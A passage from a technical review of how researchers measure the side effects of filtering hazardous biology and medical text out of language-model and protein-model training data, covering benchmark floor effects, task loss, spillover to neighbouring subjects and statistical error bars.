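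O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They trained only until the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, and spent the rest of their budget on more filtering experiments. That model reached 52.79%, while OLMo-2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, open models of similar size, scored 67.32% and 72.43%. Newer models of this size do much better on tests of knowledge. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that scores 70.0% on multiple-choice science questions and 80.4% on questions from other fields. These questions differ from MMLU's, so the scores are only loosely comparable with the MMLU score of 44.92%. The model was trained on 6 trillion tokens, about 11 times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used.

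The capability loss could be different in a stronger model. Rathi and Radford found that filtering suppresses its target more effectively as models grow. It might also do more damage to related knowledge, or stronger models might recover that knowledge from the remaining text. We can't tell which from two studies of weak models.

### Guessing from the answer choices

The formula for k assumes that a model without knowledge guesses at random, but such a model can often do better by looking at the answer choices. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. Their two main filtered models scored lower on the full test, at 39.91% and 41.16%.

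To find questions that could be answered from the choices alone, O'Brien and colleagues gave three stronger language models the answer choices without the questions. The models scored between 50% and 55%. O'Brien and colleagues then removed the 405 of 1,273 questions that all three models answered correctly and kept the other 868 as a more robust version.

| | All questions | Guessable questions | Robust questions |
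|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Keyword list in both stages | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |
| Keyword list, then list and classifier | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |

Guessable questions can make the full test understate how much knowledge a model lost. The model in the last row lost 51% of its above-chance score on the robust questions but only 34% on the guessable ones. This doesn't always happen, as the model in the middle row lost about half on both kinds. Spotting the likely answer seems to require some familiarity with the subject, which a filter can also remove.

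O'Brien and colleagues corrected for shortcuts only in their test of unwanted knowledge. They ran the general benchmarks, including MMLU, in their standard form. If MMLU has similar shortcuts, a filtered model could still get some questions right without knowing their content, and its score would understate the capability cost. The study therefore measures the intended loss of knowledge more reliably than the accidental loss.

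Cloze scoring reduces this kind of guessing. In the usual multiple-choice format, the prompt lists the answers and the model picks a letter. In the cloze format, as *OLMES* (2024) defines it, the prompt leaves out the choices. The researcher puts each answer after the question separately, records its probability under the model, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice. Long answers are less probable because they contain more text, so researchers usually adjust for length. If "ribosome" has a log-probability of −4 and "the inner mitochondrial membrane" has −9, the short answer scores higher before adjustment. Dividing by the number of characters gives −0.50 and −0.28, so the long answer then scores higher.

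The question format can change the conclusion. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, the model filtered with the keyword list in both stages scored 35.37% on the robust multiple-choice questions, more than 10 points above chance. In the cloze format, on a slightly different set of questions, the same model scored 24.44%, no better than guessing. The unfiltered model scored 42.97% and 36.34%, respectively. The filtered model therefore kept 58% of the unfiltered model's above-chance score on multiple choice and none of it in the cloze format. A benign subject that looks intact on a multiple-choice exam could look worse in the cloze format.

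Cloze scoring also suits weak models, which may assign high probability to the text of the correct answer without having learned to connect it to a letter such as B. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) notes that smaller base models need the cloze format while larger ones can handle multiple choice, and reports whichever gives the higher score. That is reasonable for comparing models of different sizes, but in a comparison of paired runs it could hide the damage from a filter that lowers scores in only one format. *Models Know Models Best* (2026), which tests both formats on 22 models and eight benchmarks, treats the differences between them as task-dependent. The safest approach is to fix the format before training and report scores from both.

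### Task loss

Accuracy throws away information. Suppose that the unfiltered model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.40, the filtered model gives it 0.30, and no wrong answer gets more than 0.25 from either. Both models get the question right and accuracy doesn't change, though the filtered model is clearly less sure. Task loss picks this up:

task loss = −ln p(correct answer | question),

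usually divided by the length of the answer. Here, before that division, it rises from 0.92 to 1.20. It works below the floor as well. If the probability falls from 0.010 to 0.005, both models get the question wrong, and task loss still rises by 0.69.

Heineman and colleagues measured how much this helps, using billion-parameter models trained on 25 different text collections. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and worst models' scores by the amount that scores fluctuate between checkpoints late in training. A benchmark with a higher ratio can detect smaller differences between models.

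| Benchmark | Ratio with the usual score | Ratio with task loss |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 |
| ARC Challenge (science questions) | 6.6 | 44.8 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 1.2 | 7.0 |
| Minerva MATH (harder mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 |

If a safety filter changed MMLU results by a tenth of the gap between the best and worst of the 25 collections, the effect would be about the size of the noise in accuracy, but 3.6 times the noise in task loss. The two mathematics benchmarks are so noisy in the usual score that even the full gap between collections is hardly larger than the noise, which may be part of why Chen and colleagues' mathematics results were erratic. Switching to task loss helps little on HellaSwag. Its scores are steady but differ little between collections, so it is not surprising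 that the filters of O'Brien and colleagues left it within 0.34 points of the baseline.

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether small models can predict which of two datasets will produce the better large model. In small models, measures based on the probability of answers predicted this at least as well as accuracy did. For HellaSwag, small models were of little help in predicting the better dataset until training compute passed a certain level.

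Task loss also has weaknesses, because it responds to wording as well as knowledge. A model that has read fewer scientific papers may give a lower probability to an answer in academic prose even though it knows the fact. If the wrong answers lose probability at the same rate, the model is no worse at choosing the right one. A measure that compares right answers with wrong ones would correct for this, but Magnusson and colleagues found that on half of their ten benchmarks, such measures were less useful in small models than the plain probability of the right answer. Task loss is also not always the better predictor. When Heineman and colleagues used small models to forecast the results of a 13-billion-parameter model on Jeopardy, a set of trivia questions, the error was 18.6% with task loss and 3.5% with the usual score. It makes sense to report both task loss and accuracy, because a rise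 in task loss with steady accuracy could mean that a stronger model or a harder test would show a real drop.

Glarou and Jaggi used task loss because accuracy can stay near chance in models of up to a billion parameters. Filtering out medical documents removed a fifth of the corpus and changed general task loss, measured on science and non-science parts of MMLU, by +0.03, −0.10, +0.01 and +0.03 at their four model sizes. So this more sensitive measure doesn't show a consistent drop in general capability either, though they trained only one model for each setting. On biology questions, however, task loss rose by 0.30 to 0.49. Token filtering raised general task loss by 0.12 to 0.16 at three of the four sizes, but Glarou and Jaggi had set its strength to match the general loss of their suppression method, so these results aren't a fair comparison of token and document filtering.

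### Harder tests

Newer science benchmarks test more than recall of facts. The Virology Capabilities Test measures whether a model can troubleshoot complicated laboratory work with viruses, and ProtocolQA consists of questions about laboratory protocols. Amazon uses both to assess weapons risk. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports ProtocolQA scores of 49% for Nova 2.0 Lite and 34% for the older Nova 1.0 Pro. Tests like these could show whether a filtered model is still useful to a working biologist, which MMLU can't. Neither O'Brien and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues used them, and *Mark, Don't Erase*, from July 2026, still measures usefulness with parts of MMLU.

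One obstacle is again the floor effect. A model that gets 45% on MMLU would probably do little better than guessing on a hard laboratory test, whether or not its training data was filtered. The virology test also includes images, and O'Brien and colleagues' models read only text. Agentic benchmarks, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, would be even harder for these models. O'Brien and colleagues skipped instruction training because they tested the models on single questions, which didn't require a fluent chatbot or an agent. *Olmo 3* (2025) notes that models trained with little compute score at chance even on ordinary mathematics and code.

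Measuring task loss may avoid this problem. Heineman and colleagues found the largest gains on programming and mathematics tasks that small models mostly fail, so a researcher could measure the probability that a filtered model assigns to the correct answer to a protocol question, even if the model cannot answer the question itself. This would test knowledge of laboratory methods, but not the ability to carry out a long task.

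A drop in the virology test score would also be hard to interpret. Amazon treats a high score as a sign of danger, but a vaccine researcher would see it as a sign that the model is useful. If a bioweapons filter lowered the score, part of the drop would be intended and part would be a loss of useful capability, and we couldn't tell from the score alone how much was each. ProtocolQA is a better test of that loss, provided that someone first sorts its questions into ones the filter should affect and ones it shouldn't.

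A strong model from a large developer would solve the floor problem only if the developer also trained the same model on unfiltered data. Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, lacks that comparison. Its developers left certain viral genomes out of the training data, and other researchers later improved some of its hazardous abilities by training it on those genomes. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filter. A harder benchmark would therefore measure how good the model is, but not the filter's effect on it.

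## How is damage to closely related subjects measured?

General benchmarks contain few questions on the subjects closest to a filter's target, so researchers test those subjects separately. They test models on several subjects at increasing distance from the target, such as medicine, biology and history, and compare how much the filter lowers scores on each.

Research on toxic language used an early form of this comparison. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found that filtering abusive text out of training data, or adjusting trained models to avoid producing it, made models worse at predicting text about minority groups and text in those groups' dialects. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found similar damage for African American English and for text that mentions minority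 groups. They attributed this to the datasets used to recognise toxicity, in which harmless language of these kinds too often appeared alongside abuse. An average over all English text would hardly have changed, because text by or about these groups is a small part of the whole. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier note that there is still little research on how filtering affects groups vulnerable to discrimination.

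### Testing at several distances

The researcher gives both models in a pair at least three tests, one each for the target, adjacent and general domains. The damage on each test is

d = loss with the filter − loss without it.

A selective filter has a large d on the target and a d near zero everywhere else. Plotting d against distance from the target shows how quickly the damage fades. If d is 1.2 for medicine, 0.4 for biology and 0 for history, the filter has also removed a good deal of biology.

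Filtering can reduce a model's knowledge of a neighbouring subject because the classifier wrongly flags text on that subject, as the toxicity classifiers did, or because the deleted text also covered it. Both effects should be weaker for subjects further from the target, so a history test can't replace a biology test.

Researchers have no standard scale of distance between subjects, so they use existing categories. Rathi and Radford used collections of papers: PubMed for medicine, the preprint site bioRxiv for biology, and arXiv and PhilPapers for everything else. They call biology a canary because it should show damage before more distant subjects do. Others have used Wikipedia's topics or the family tree of viruses.

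### Why a neighbour can get worse while other subjects improve

Shilov and colleagues trained models of 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with biology as the target. They averaged the results over three training runs. They assigned each article the highest-scoring of 64 topics from Wikipedia's own classification service. Their weak filter removes only biology articles. Their strict filter also removes medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, the three topics they use as the adjacent domain.

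The weak filter improved the loss on culture, geography and history but worsened it on the adjacent topics. The improvement is the displacement effect described earlier. Without biology's 3.7% of the tokens, every other topic appeared about 3.8% more often (1 / 0.963).

Medical text increased by the same 3.8% as history text, but the medicine score still fell. The history score benefited from the extra text because removing the biology articles took away little that was relevant to history. An article on cell division teaches a model very little about medieval trade. Medical articles rely on knowledge of cells, genes and bacteria, which the biology articles had explained, and a little more medical text didn't make up for losing them. The measured damage understates how much the biology articles had contributed to medicine, because the extra medical text offset part of the loss.

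Some of the damage may also come from assigning each article only one topic. An article on a disease-causing bacterium belongs to both biology and medicine, but if it scores slightly higher for biology, the weak filter deletes it and the model loses medical text directly.

The strict filter improved general loss even more than the weak one but, as expected, did far more damage to the adjacent topics, because it deleted articles about them. Shilov and colleagues convert these losses into training compute (explained in a later section). By that measure, the strict filter did almost ten times as much damage to adjacent topics such as chemistry and medicine (67% against 7%), while removing only slightly more biology (96% against 95%). A developer who looked only at general loss would have picked the strictly filtered model over both the weakly filtered and unfiltered ones.

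Shilov and colleagues' method confines biology to removable parameters, and its performance on adjacent topics was between that of the two filters. It trains on the medical and chemical articles that the strict filter deletes, so the model keeps some of the knowledge in them. Shilov and colleagues also repeated the experiment with military and warfare as the target and history, biography and transportation as the adjacent topics. The trends were similar, so the trade-off is not limited to biology.

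### How large is a loss of 0.44?

In Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, which have 1.03 billion parameters, document filtering changed general loss by −0.02 nats and biology task loss by +0.44 nats (a nat is the unit of loss calculated with natural logarithms). General loss is averaged over every token of ordinary web pages, including words like "the" and "of" that need no specialist knowledge, while task loss is averaged over only the tokens in the correct answers to exam questions. Comparing the two changes therefore mixes the effect of a subject's distance from the filtered material with the effect of changing the type of test.

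A fairer comparison uses exam questions at every distance. Raising the loss by x multiplies the typical probability of a token by e^−x, so changes in loss can also be expressed as probabilities. The last column is for a correct answer five tokens long.

| Test | Change in loss | Probability of each token | Probability of a five-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | +1.27 | 72% lower | about 570 times lower |
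| Biology questions | +0.44 | 36% lower | about 9 times lower |
| Other exam subjects | +0.03 | 3% lower | 14% lower |
| General web text | −0.02 | 2% higher | – |

Biology lost about a third as much as medicine and about fifteen times as much as the other exam subjects. A ninefold fall in the probability of the right answer makes the model much less likely to produce that answer in its own words, though it doesn't mean nine times as many mistakes. The biology questions come from high-school and college exams, so the loss affects commonly taught material rather than obscure research knowledge.

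This pattern matters because the loss affects a particular group of users. A history teacher would notice no difference between the two models, but a biology student might find the filtered one worse. The loss could look negligible when averaged over all users. Biologists are also among the people who would benefit most from a capable scientific assistant.

Glarou and Jaggi's filter was deliberately broad, which probably explains much of the damage. On labelled test documents, it caught 99% of the medical ones, but only 45% of what it removed was medical. Their labelling scheme has separate classes for veterinary medicine, molecular biology and the biology of whole organisms, so removing a page on any of these counts as a mistake. They don't break down the mistakes, but many are probably biology pages. The 0.44 is therefore the damage done by this filter, and a more precise one might do less.

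Each model was trained only once, but the biology increase appeared at all four model sizes. For the three smaller sizes, using scores from the final checkpoint alone instead of an average over four late checkpoints changed the biology figure by at most 0.06. The increase is too large and too consistent to be explained by the choice of checkpoint.

### Comparing damage across methods and tests

Dividing the biology increase by the medical increase gives a rough measure of spillover. Lower values mean a more selective method. Glarou and Jaggi compared four methods on the 1.03-billion-parameter models. One was RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's internal response to the target subject. They applied RMU to the filtered model.

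| Method | Medical task loss | Biology task loss | Biology ÷ medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | 0.35 |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | 0.33 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | 0.24 |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | +4.09 | +0.59 | 0.14 |

The ratio overstates how selective suppression is, which is partly why suppression looks the most selective by far. Suppression trains the model to give the correct medical word a low probability. This raises the medical loss above that of a model that has merely read no medical text, and so lowers the ratio. The biology column is easier to interpret. Suppression damaged biology more than document filtering alone did (0.59 against 0.44), though much less than RMU did.

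Shilov and colleagues met the same problem, because setting parameters to zero can leave some tokens with unreasonably low probabilities. After training each model they compared, they fitted one adjustment per vocabulary token (50,257 in all) to correct these probabilities. They also checked individual tokens in the biology test and found that the higher loss after their method came from a broad increase across many tokens, not from a few extreme ones. The same check would be useful on a test of an adjacent subject, where a few missing technical terms could make the subject look more damaged than it is.

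The ratio also depends on the kind of test. In Glarou and Jaggi's smallest models, with 113 million parameters, document filtering raised loss 1.29 times as much on biology abstracts from bioRxiv as on medical text from PubMed. But the same models' exam scores fell only 0.35 times as much in biology as in medicine.

One likely explanation is that abstracts pack technical terms into a few sentences, whereas full medical articles also contain long stretches of routine prose that any model predicts well. Those easy tokens dilute the medical loss. Plots of damage against distance have this problem in general. If the adjacent test consists of dense abstracts and the general test consists of ordinary web pages, part of the slope comes from the style of writing rather than the subject. Using the same format at every distance, as with the exam questions, mostly avoids this problem.

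### Comparing filters at equal strength

A single pair of models shows how much of the target and of the adjacent domain one filter removed. It can't show whether another filter is better, because a more lenient filter will usually do less damage to both. Rathi and Radford therefore varied the threshold. For both token filtering and document filtering, they trained a separate 521-million-parameter model at each of a series of thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all training tokens. Plotting medical loss against biology loss then gives a curve for each method.

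At any given medical loss, the token-filtered models had a lower biology loss, so a developer could remove the same amount of medical knowledge and keep more biology. The curves also show that the more tokens a filter removed, the more it raised the loss on text worth keeping. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic saw something similar with their weapons filter, which mainly damaged natural science capability when they set it too aggressively.

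Token filtering has an advantage because documents often mix medical and non-medical text. Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. If the flagged documents are of average length, deleting them removes non-medical text amounting to about 9% of the corpus. Much of that text is likely to be biology, since it comes from the same pages. Document filtering also leaves a lot of medical text in the corpus. Only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, so most of the documents that passed the filter still contained some. Removing those tokens by deleting whole documents would eliminate most of the corpus.

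Glarou and Jaggi's results don't show the same advantage. The ratios for token and document filtering are almost identical in the table above and within 0.02 of each other at the three smaller sizes. But the two studies are hard to compare. Glarou and Jaggi's token filter removed much more medical knowledge than their document filter, and a document filter strict enough to match it might have done more damage to biology. They tested only one strength of document filtering, so their results can't be used to check this. The measures also differ, because Rathi and Radford measured loss on papers in this experiment, whereas Glarou and Jaggi's ratios come from exam questions.

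Rathi and Radford also compared classifiers of different quality, setting each one's threshold so that it flagged exactly 20% of tokens. Filtering with better classifiers did less damage to performance on non-medical text for the same loss of medical capability. Some of the damage therefore comes from labelling mistakes, which a developer can reduce with more work.

Rathi and Radford tested their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. After a short round of training on the question format, the filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. The paper's main text reports no noticeable drop on subjects the filtering was meant to preserve, but the chart's caption notes that token filtering slightly reduced performance in biology, with no effect on other sciences or non-scientific subjects. This matches the distance method's prediction that damage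 appears first in the subject nearest to the filtered one.

This drop is surprisingly small, given that Glarou and Jaggi found a large increase in biology task loss. The difference probably has to do with the measure, since task loss can rise while accuracy stays the same. A biology test of a few hundred multiple-choice questions is also too imprecise to rule out damage of the size that Glarou and Jaggi found. In addition, Rathi and Radford's models were larger. The amount of text removed doesn't explain the difference, since Rathi and Radford's document filter flagged 18% of documents and Glarou and Jaggi's removed 20% of tokens, and the document-filtered model did about as well on biology as the token-filtered ones.

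### A sharper boundary in protein models

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere applied the distance method to protein models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the ESM-2 models they used learn to predict hidden amino acids much as a language model predicts words. The target was viral proteins, because a model that works well on these could help someone design a dangerous virus.

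In biology, existing categories can be used to measure how close a subject is to the removed data. The researchers defined nested groups of proteins and used four of them as filters. The widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms. The second removed all viral proteins, the third removed only those of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex life, and the narrowest removed only those of viruses that infect humans. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on about 315 billion tokens each, and tested them on held-out proteins from each group and on 3,000 non-viral proteins.

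In the 650-million-parameter models, the narrowest filter removed 0.11% of the training proteins and raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102, while the widest removed 4.8% and raised it by 0.161. The loss on non-viral proteins stayed within 0.008 of the unfiltered model's at every size. The widest filter's spillover was therefore at most about 5% of the increase in viral loss, compared with 35% from medicine to biology in Glarou and Jaggi's largest models.

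Two other tests gave similar results. In one, the models predicted how mutations affect a protein. At 3 billion parameters, removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the correlation between predictions and laboratory results by 0.124 for viral proteins and left it almost unchanged for the others. In the other test, the models predicted which distant parts of a protein chain touch when it folds. Precision fell by 2.80 percentage points for viral proteins and rose by 0.60 points for non-viral ones. The improvement may be another case of the displacement effect.

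The low spillover seems to occur because training on one protein family does little to improve the model on others. When the researchers removed only some viral families, the damage was largely limited to those families, even though the others were also viral. They conclude that the models learned each family mainly from its own examples. Medicine and biology overlap more, since a textbook chapter on the immune system is useful for both. The protein data also has cleaner labels, because a database records each protein's organism, whereas a text classifier can only predict a page's topic.

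The result may still understate the damage to the nearest non-viral proteins. A random sample of 3,000 is more like a general test than an adjacent one, because most of the proteins in it have no close viral relative. Suppose that 60 of them do, and that the filter raises the loss on those by 0.3, about twice the average damage to viral proteins. The sample average would rise by only 0.006 (0.3 × 60/3,000), which is inside the reported range. Damage was concentrated in this way within the target. At 3 billion parameters, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the increase in viral loss when the filter removed all viral proteins. Testing the non-viral relatives of viral proteins separately would show whether damage is also concentrated outside the target.

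The researchers trained each model only once and used a single model family. Their result shows that a filter can have very little spillover when the data separates cleanly, but it provides little evidence about how much spillover a filter on scientific text would cause.

### Where does the target end?

All these results depend on which subjects the researchers count as part of the target, because that choice determines whether lost virology knowledge counts as success or damage. Researchers can't determine from the training runs which subjects belong in the target.

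O'Brien and colleagues used high-school and college biology as their adjacent test and left out virology and medical genetics. This choice is reasonable because they measured the target with WMDP-Bio, and most of its six topics concern viruses, including dual-use virology, pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential and viral vectors. One sample question asks which mutations appeared when the H5N1 influenza virus became transmissible through the air between mammals. A model that can't answer such questions will probably also do worse on a virology exam, and counting that drop as damage would treat the filter's intended effect as a fault.

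The choice of exams affects the conclusion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter lowers scores by 2 points on each of two biology exams, 10 points on medical genetics and 20 points on virology. The average drop is 2 points across the biology exams alone and 8.5 points across all four. The first average suits a developer who is willing to give up virology, and the second suits one whose customers include hospital laboratories.

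O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on the biology exams. High-school and college biology are fairly far from the filters' target, which probably helped. With one of the two filters, the midtraining swap described earlier probably also helped by adding ordinary biology text. The result is good evidence that a filter can preserve basic biology knowledge, but it doesn't show whether a filter can do the same for virology.

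Rathi and Radford defined medicine mainly by the topics in the medical exams they planned to use. They included virology, immunology, human physiology, neurology and medical genetics, and left out epidemiology, public health, psychiatry, pregnancy and childcare. This matches the filter to the test, but it creates some odd distinctions between related subjects. For example, a page on how influenza infects a cell counts as medicine, but a page on how it spreads through a city does not.

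Glarou and Jaggi used nearly the same definition for their filter, but divided the bioRxiv papers differently. They put eight subjects, including neuroscience, microbiology and epidemiology, into a medically related group and used the other 18 as their biology test. Epidemiology therefore counts as non-medical for the filter but medically related in the test. When they added suppression to filtering, the damage was greater on the medically related papers than on the other biology tests at every model size. Moving those eight subjects into the biology test would have increased the measured damage to biology.

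Their exam questions have the opposite problem. High-school biology normally covers hormones, the heart and the immune system, which the filter's definition treats as medicine. Some of the 0.44 increase may therefore be an intended loss of medical knowledge that is counted as damage to biology. Sorting the 454 questions by hand would show how much, and would take little effort compared with training the models.

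A test can also miss damage when the same labels define both the test and the filter. Rathi and Radford removed medical tokens from their biology test using the labelling method that supplied the examples for their token classifier. This keeps the intended loss of medical knowledge out of the biology score, but it can also hide labelling mistakes. If the method wrongly labels the vocabulary of plant diseases as medical, those words disappear from both the training data and the test, and the model loses that knowledge without any change in its biology loss. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge a similar weakness in their general and medical web tests, which they selected with the filter's own classifier. Their exam questions and paper collections come from elsewhere, so these provide a partial check.

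Researchers can report disputed subjects separately so that their conclusions depend less on where they draw the boundary between the target and related subjects. For O'Brien and colleagues, that would mean one score for the WMDP questions, one for virology and medical genetics, one for basic biology and one for everything else. A reader who considers virology too dangerous to keep could ignore a drop in the second score, while a reader who needs virology could count the drop as damage. Choosing the groups before training also helps, because a researcher who has seen the results could move a badly damaged subject into the target and make the filter look more precise.

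## Can a small cost be told apart from chance?

If a filtered model scores 1.7 points lower on an exam than an unfiltered one, the filter may not have caused the difference. The exam contains only some of the questions its writers could have asked, and another selection would have given each model a slightly different score. Training is also partly random. If a researcher trains the same model twice, with different initial weights or the documents in a different order, the two copies get different scores. A longer exam reduces the error from the choice of questions. Measuring the variation between copies requires training more of them, which costs far more than adding questions.

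### Error from the choice of questions

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

About 95% of the time, the score lies within 1.96 standard errors of what the model would get on the full set. If the errors of models A and B are independent, the standard error of the difference between them is

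SE_diff = √(SE_A² + SE_B²).

On MMLU's 14,042 questions, O'Brien and colleagues' model trained on unfiltered data scored 44.92%, and the model whose data was filtered with the keyword list in both stages scored 43.21%. Each score has a standard error of 0.42 points, so the drop of 1.71 points has a standard error of 0.59 and is 2.9 standard errors from zero. If the two models were equally good, the choice of questions would produce a gap this large only about 0.4% of the time. The 95% interval for the drop runs from 0.6 to 2.9 points.

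That makes the drop statistically significant, which by convention means that chance would produce such a gap less than 5% of the time. But O'Brien and colleagues compared four filtered models with the baseline on four benchmarks. Across those 16 comparisons, chance would produce at least one gap this unlikely around 6% of the time.

By the same calculation, the puzzling 0.91-point MMLU gap between the two models with the classifier in midtraining is only 1.5 standard errors, so the choice of questions could explain it.

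Smaller tests are much less precise. O'Brien and colleagues' test of high-school and college biology has only 454 questions. For models that get about half of them right, the standard error is 2.3 points for each score and 3.3 for the difference. An observed drop must exceed 6.5 points to be significant. A real drop of exactly 6.5 points would pass that threshold only half the time, because the observed drop is as likely to fall below the real one as above it. To find a real drop 80% of the time, it has to be at least

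δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE_diff,

which is 9.3 points here. For a model that scores 50%, that is more than a third of its above-chance score. A real drop of 5 points would go unnoticed about two times in three. The finding that filtering left basic biology intact is therefore weaker than it looks. The problem is common: *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, cites work by Card and colleagues from 2020 showing that many standard language tests are too small for the effects that papers claim.

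LAMBADA has about 5,000 passages, which gives a standard error of 1.0 point for the difference between two models that score near 50%. One of the filtered models scored 6.97 points higher than the unfiltered one. That is seven standard errors, so the choice of passages can't explain it. It must come from variation between training runs, the changed mix of training text, or how O'Brien and colleagues ran the test.

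### Comparing models question by question

The 9-point threshold assumes that the two models' errors are independent. In practice, both models take the same exam and tend to find the same questions hard. Miller recommends subtracting their results question by question, which removes the noise they share:

SE_paired = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B),

where r is the correlation between the two sets of results. If r is 0.5 and the models score about the same, the standard error of the difference is no larger than that of a single score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that this is a good rule of thumb for many benchmarks.

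Only the questions on which the models disagree affect the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both models answer 180 of the 454 biology questions correctly and both get 160 wrong. The unfiltered model alone is right on 70, and the filtered model alone is right on 44. The drop is 26 questions, or 5.7 points. With b = 70 and c = 44, the paired standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(114 − 1.5) / 454 ≈ 2.3 points.

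The drop from 55.1% to 49.3% is 2.5 paired standard errors, which is statistically significant. A researcher who had only those two overall scores would calculate a standard error of 3.3 points and conclude that the drop might be chance.

For the real MMLU scores, Wang's rule gives a standard error of about 0.42 points, so the 1.71-point drop is about four standard errors. For the biology test, the rule lowers the smallest drop a researcher would detect 80% of the time from 9.3 to 6.6 points. O'Brien and colleagues released their models, so anyone could run this comparison and replace the rule of thumb with a measured value.

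A higher correlation would help more, but small models may not reach it. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size. By the end of training, runs of the same size agreed in their answers to two sets of science questions at only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two such models would disagree on many questions even if both were trained on unfiltered data.

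Researchers can also reduce the noise without adding questions. Miller suggests scoring each question by the probability that the model gives to the right answer, instead of marking it right or wrong. In his idealised example, where these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this cuts the variance of a score by two thirds. With 454 questions and a correlation of 0.5, the smallest detectable drop would then be about 4 points of average probability. Researchers can also average over checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. Wang compared two training runs on 500 software-repair tasks. The gap between the runs was 1.7 paired standard errors with a single checkpoint from each, and 3.5 after averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints.

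Grouped questions have the opposite effect. The reading-comprehension test DROP has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error of one model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. A biology test with several questions on each research paper would have the same problem. Understated standard errors may be widespread. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

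### Variation between training runs

None of these formulas measures how a score would change if the researcher trained the model again. Using the same random seed for both models doesn't solve the problem, because deleting documents shifts all the text that follows, so the filtered model trains on the remaining text in different batches. Tice and colleagues suggest that reshuffled data may have caused some of the changes in their capability scores.

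Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their initial weights, each on 210 billion tokens. The table gives the standard deviation of scores across the models, averaged over checkpoints, next to the standard error from the choice of questions (the paper's 95% intervals divided by 1.96). Both are in percentage points.

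| Benchmark | Questions | Error from choice of questions | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 14,042 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| MMLU, cloze | 14,042 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 3,610 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 1.02 | 0.41 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,165 | 1.40 | 0.80 |

Madaan and colleagues correctly write that the variation between runs is generally well below the 95% interval, but this compares one standard deviation with about two standard errors. The standard deviation between runs is larger than one standard error on five of their 14 tests, including MMLU in its usual format. The total variation between runs is probably larger than they measured, because all ten copies of the model were trained on the data in the same order.

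Comparing models question by question accounts for some of this variation. If a new seed randomly changes which questions the model answers correctly, the paired standard error already includes that variation. But if the seed makes the model better or worse on many questions at once, the paired standard error is too small. Wang tested for this with pairs of models that differed only in their seed. If the paired test were reliable, about 5% of these pairs would differ significantly at the usual threshold. More did on Natural Questions, and fewer did on HellaSwag. The table shows the same contrast, but it may not be independent evidence, because Wang thanks Madaan for sharing data and may have used the same ten models.

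The standard deviation of the gap between two single runs is √2 times that of one score. With a standard deviation of 0.57 points for one MMLU score, the gap's is 0.81 points. The 1.71-point drop is 2.1 times that, which would make it borderline. But Madaan and colleagues' models were still scoring near chance on multiple-choice MMLU, with an average of 25.86%, so their variation may not apply to a model that scores 45%. In the cloze format, where they did better than chance, the variation was less than half as large.

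Heineman and colleagues looked for a way to estimate this noise that takes less compute. They trained 20 models with a billion parameters, varying the initial weights in ten of them and the data order in the other ten. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between late checkpoints of a single run also tended to vary more between runs. Variation between checkpoints explained 82% of the differences between benchmarks in noise from initial weights, and 86% for noise from data order. Researchers usually save checkpoints anyway, so this measure needs no extra training. It shows which benchmarks are noisy, but it may understate how much scores vary between runs, because neighbouring checkpoints share nearly all of their training.

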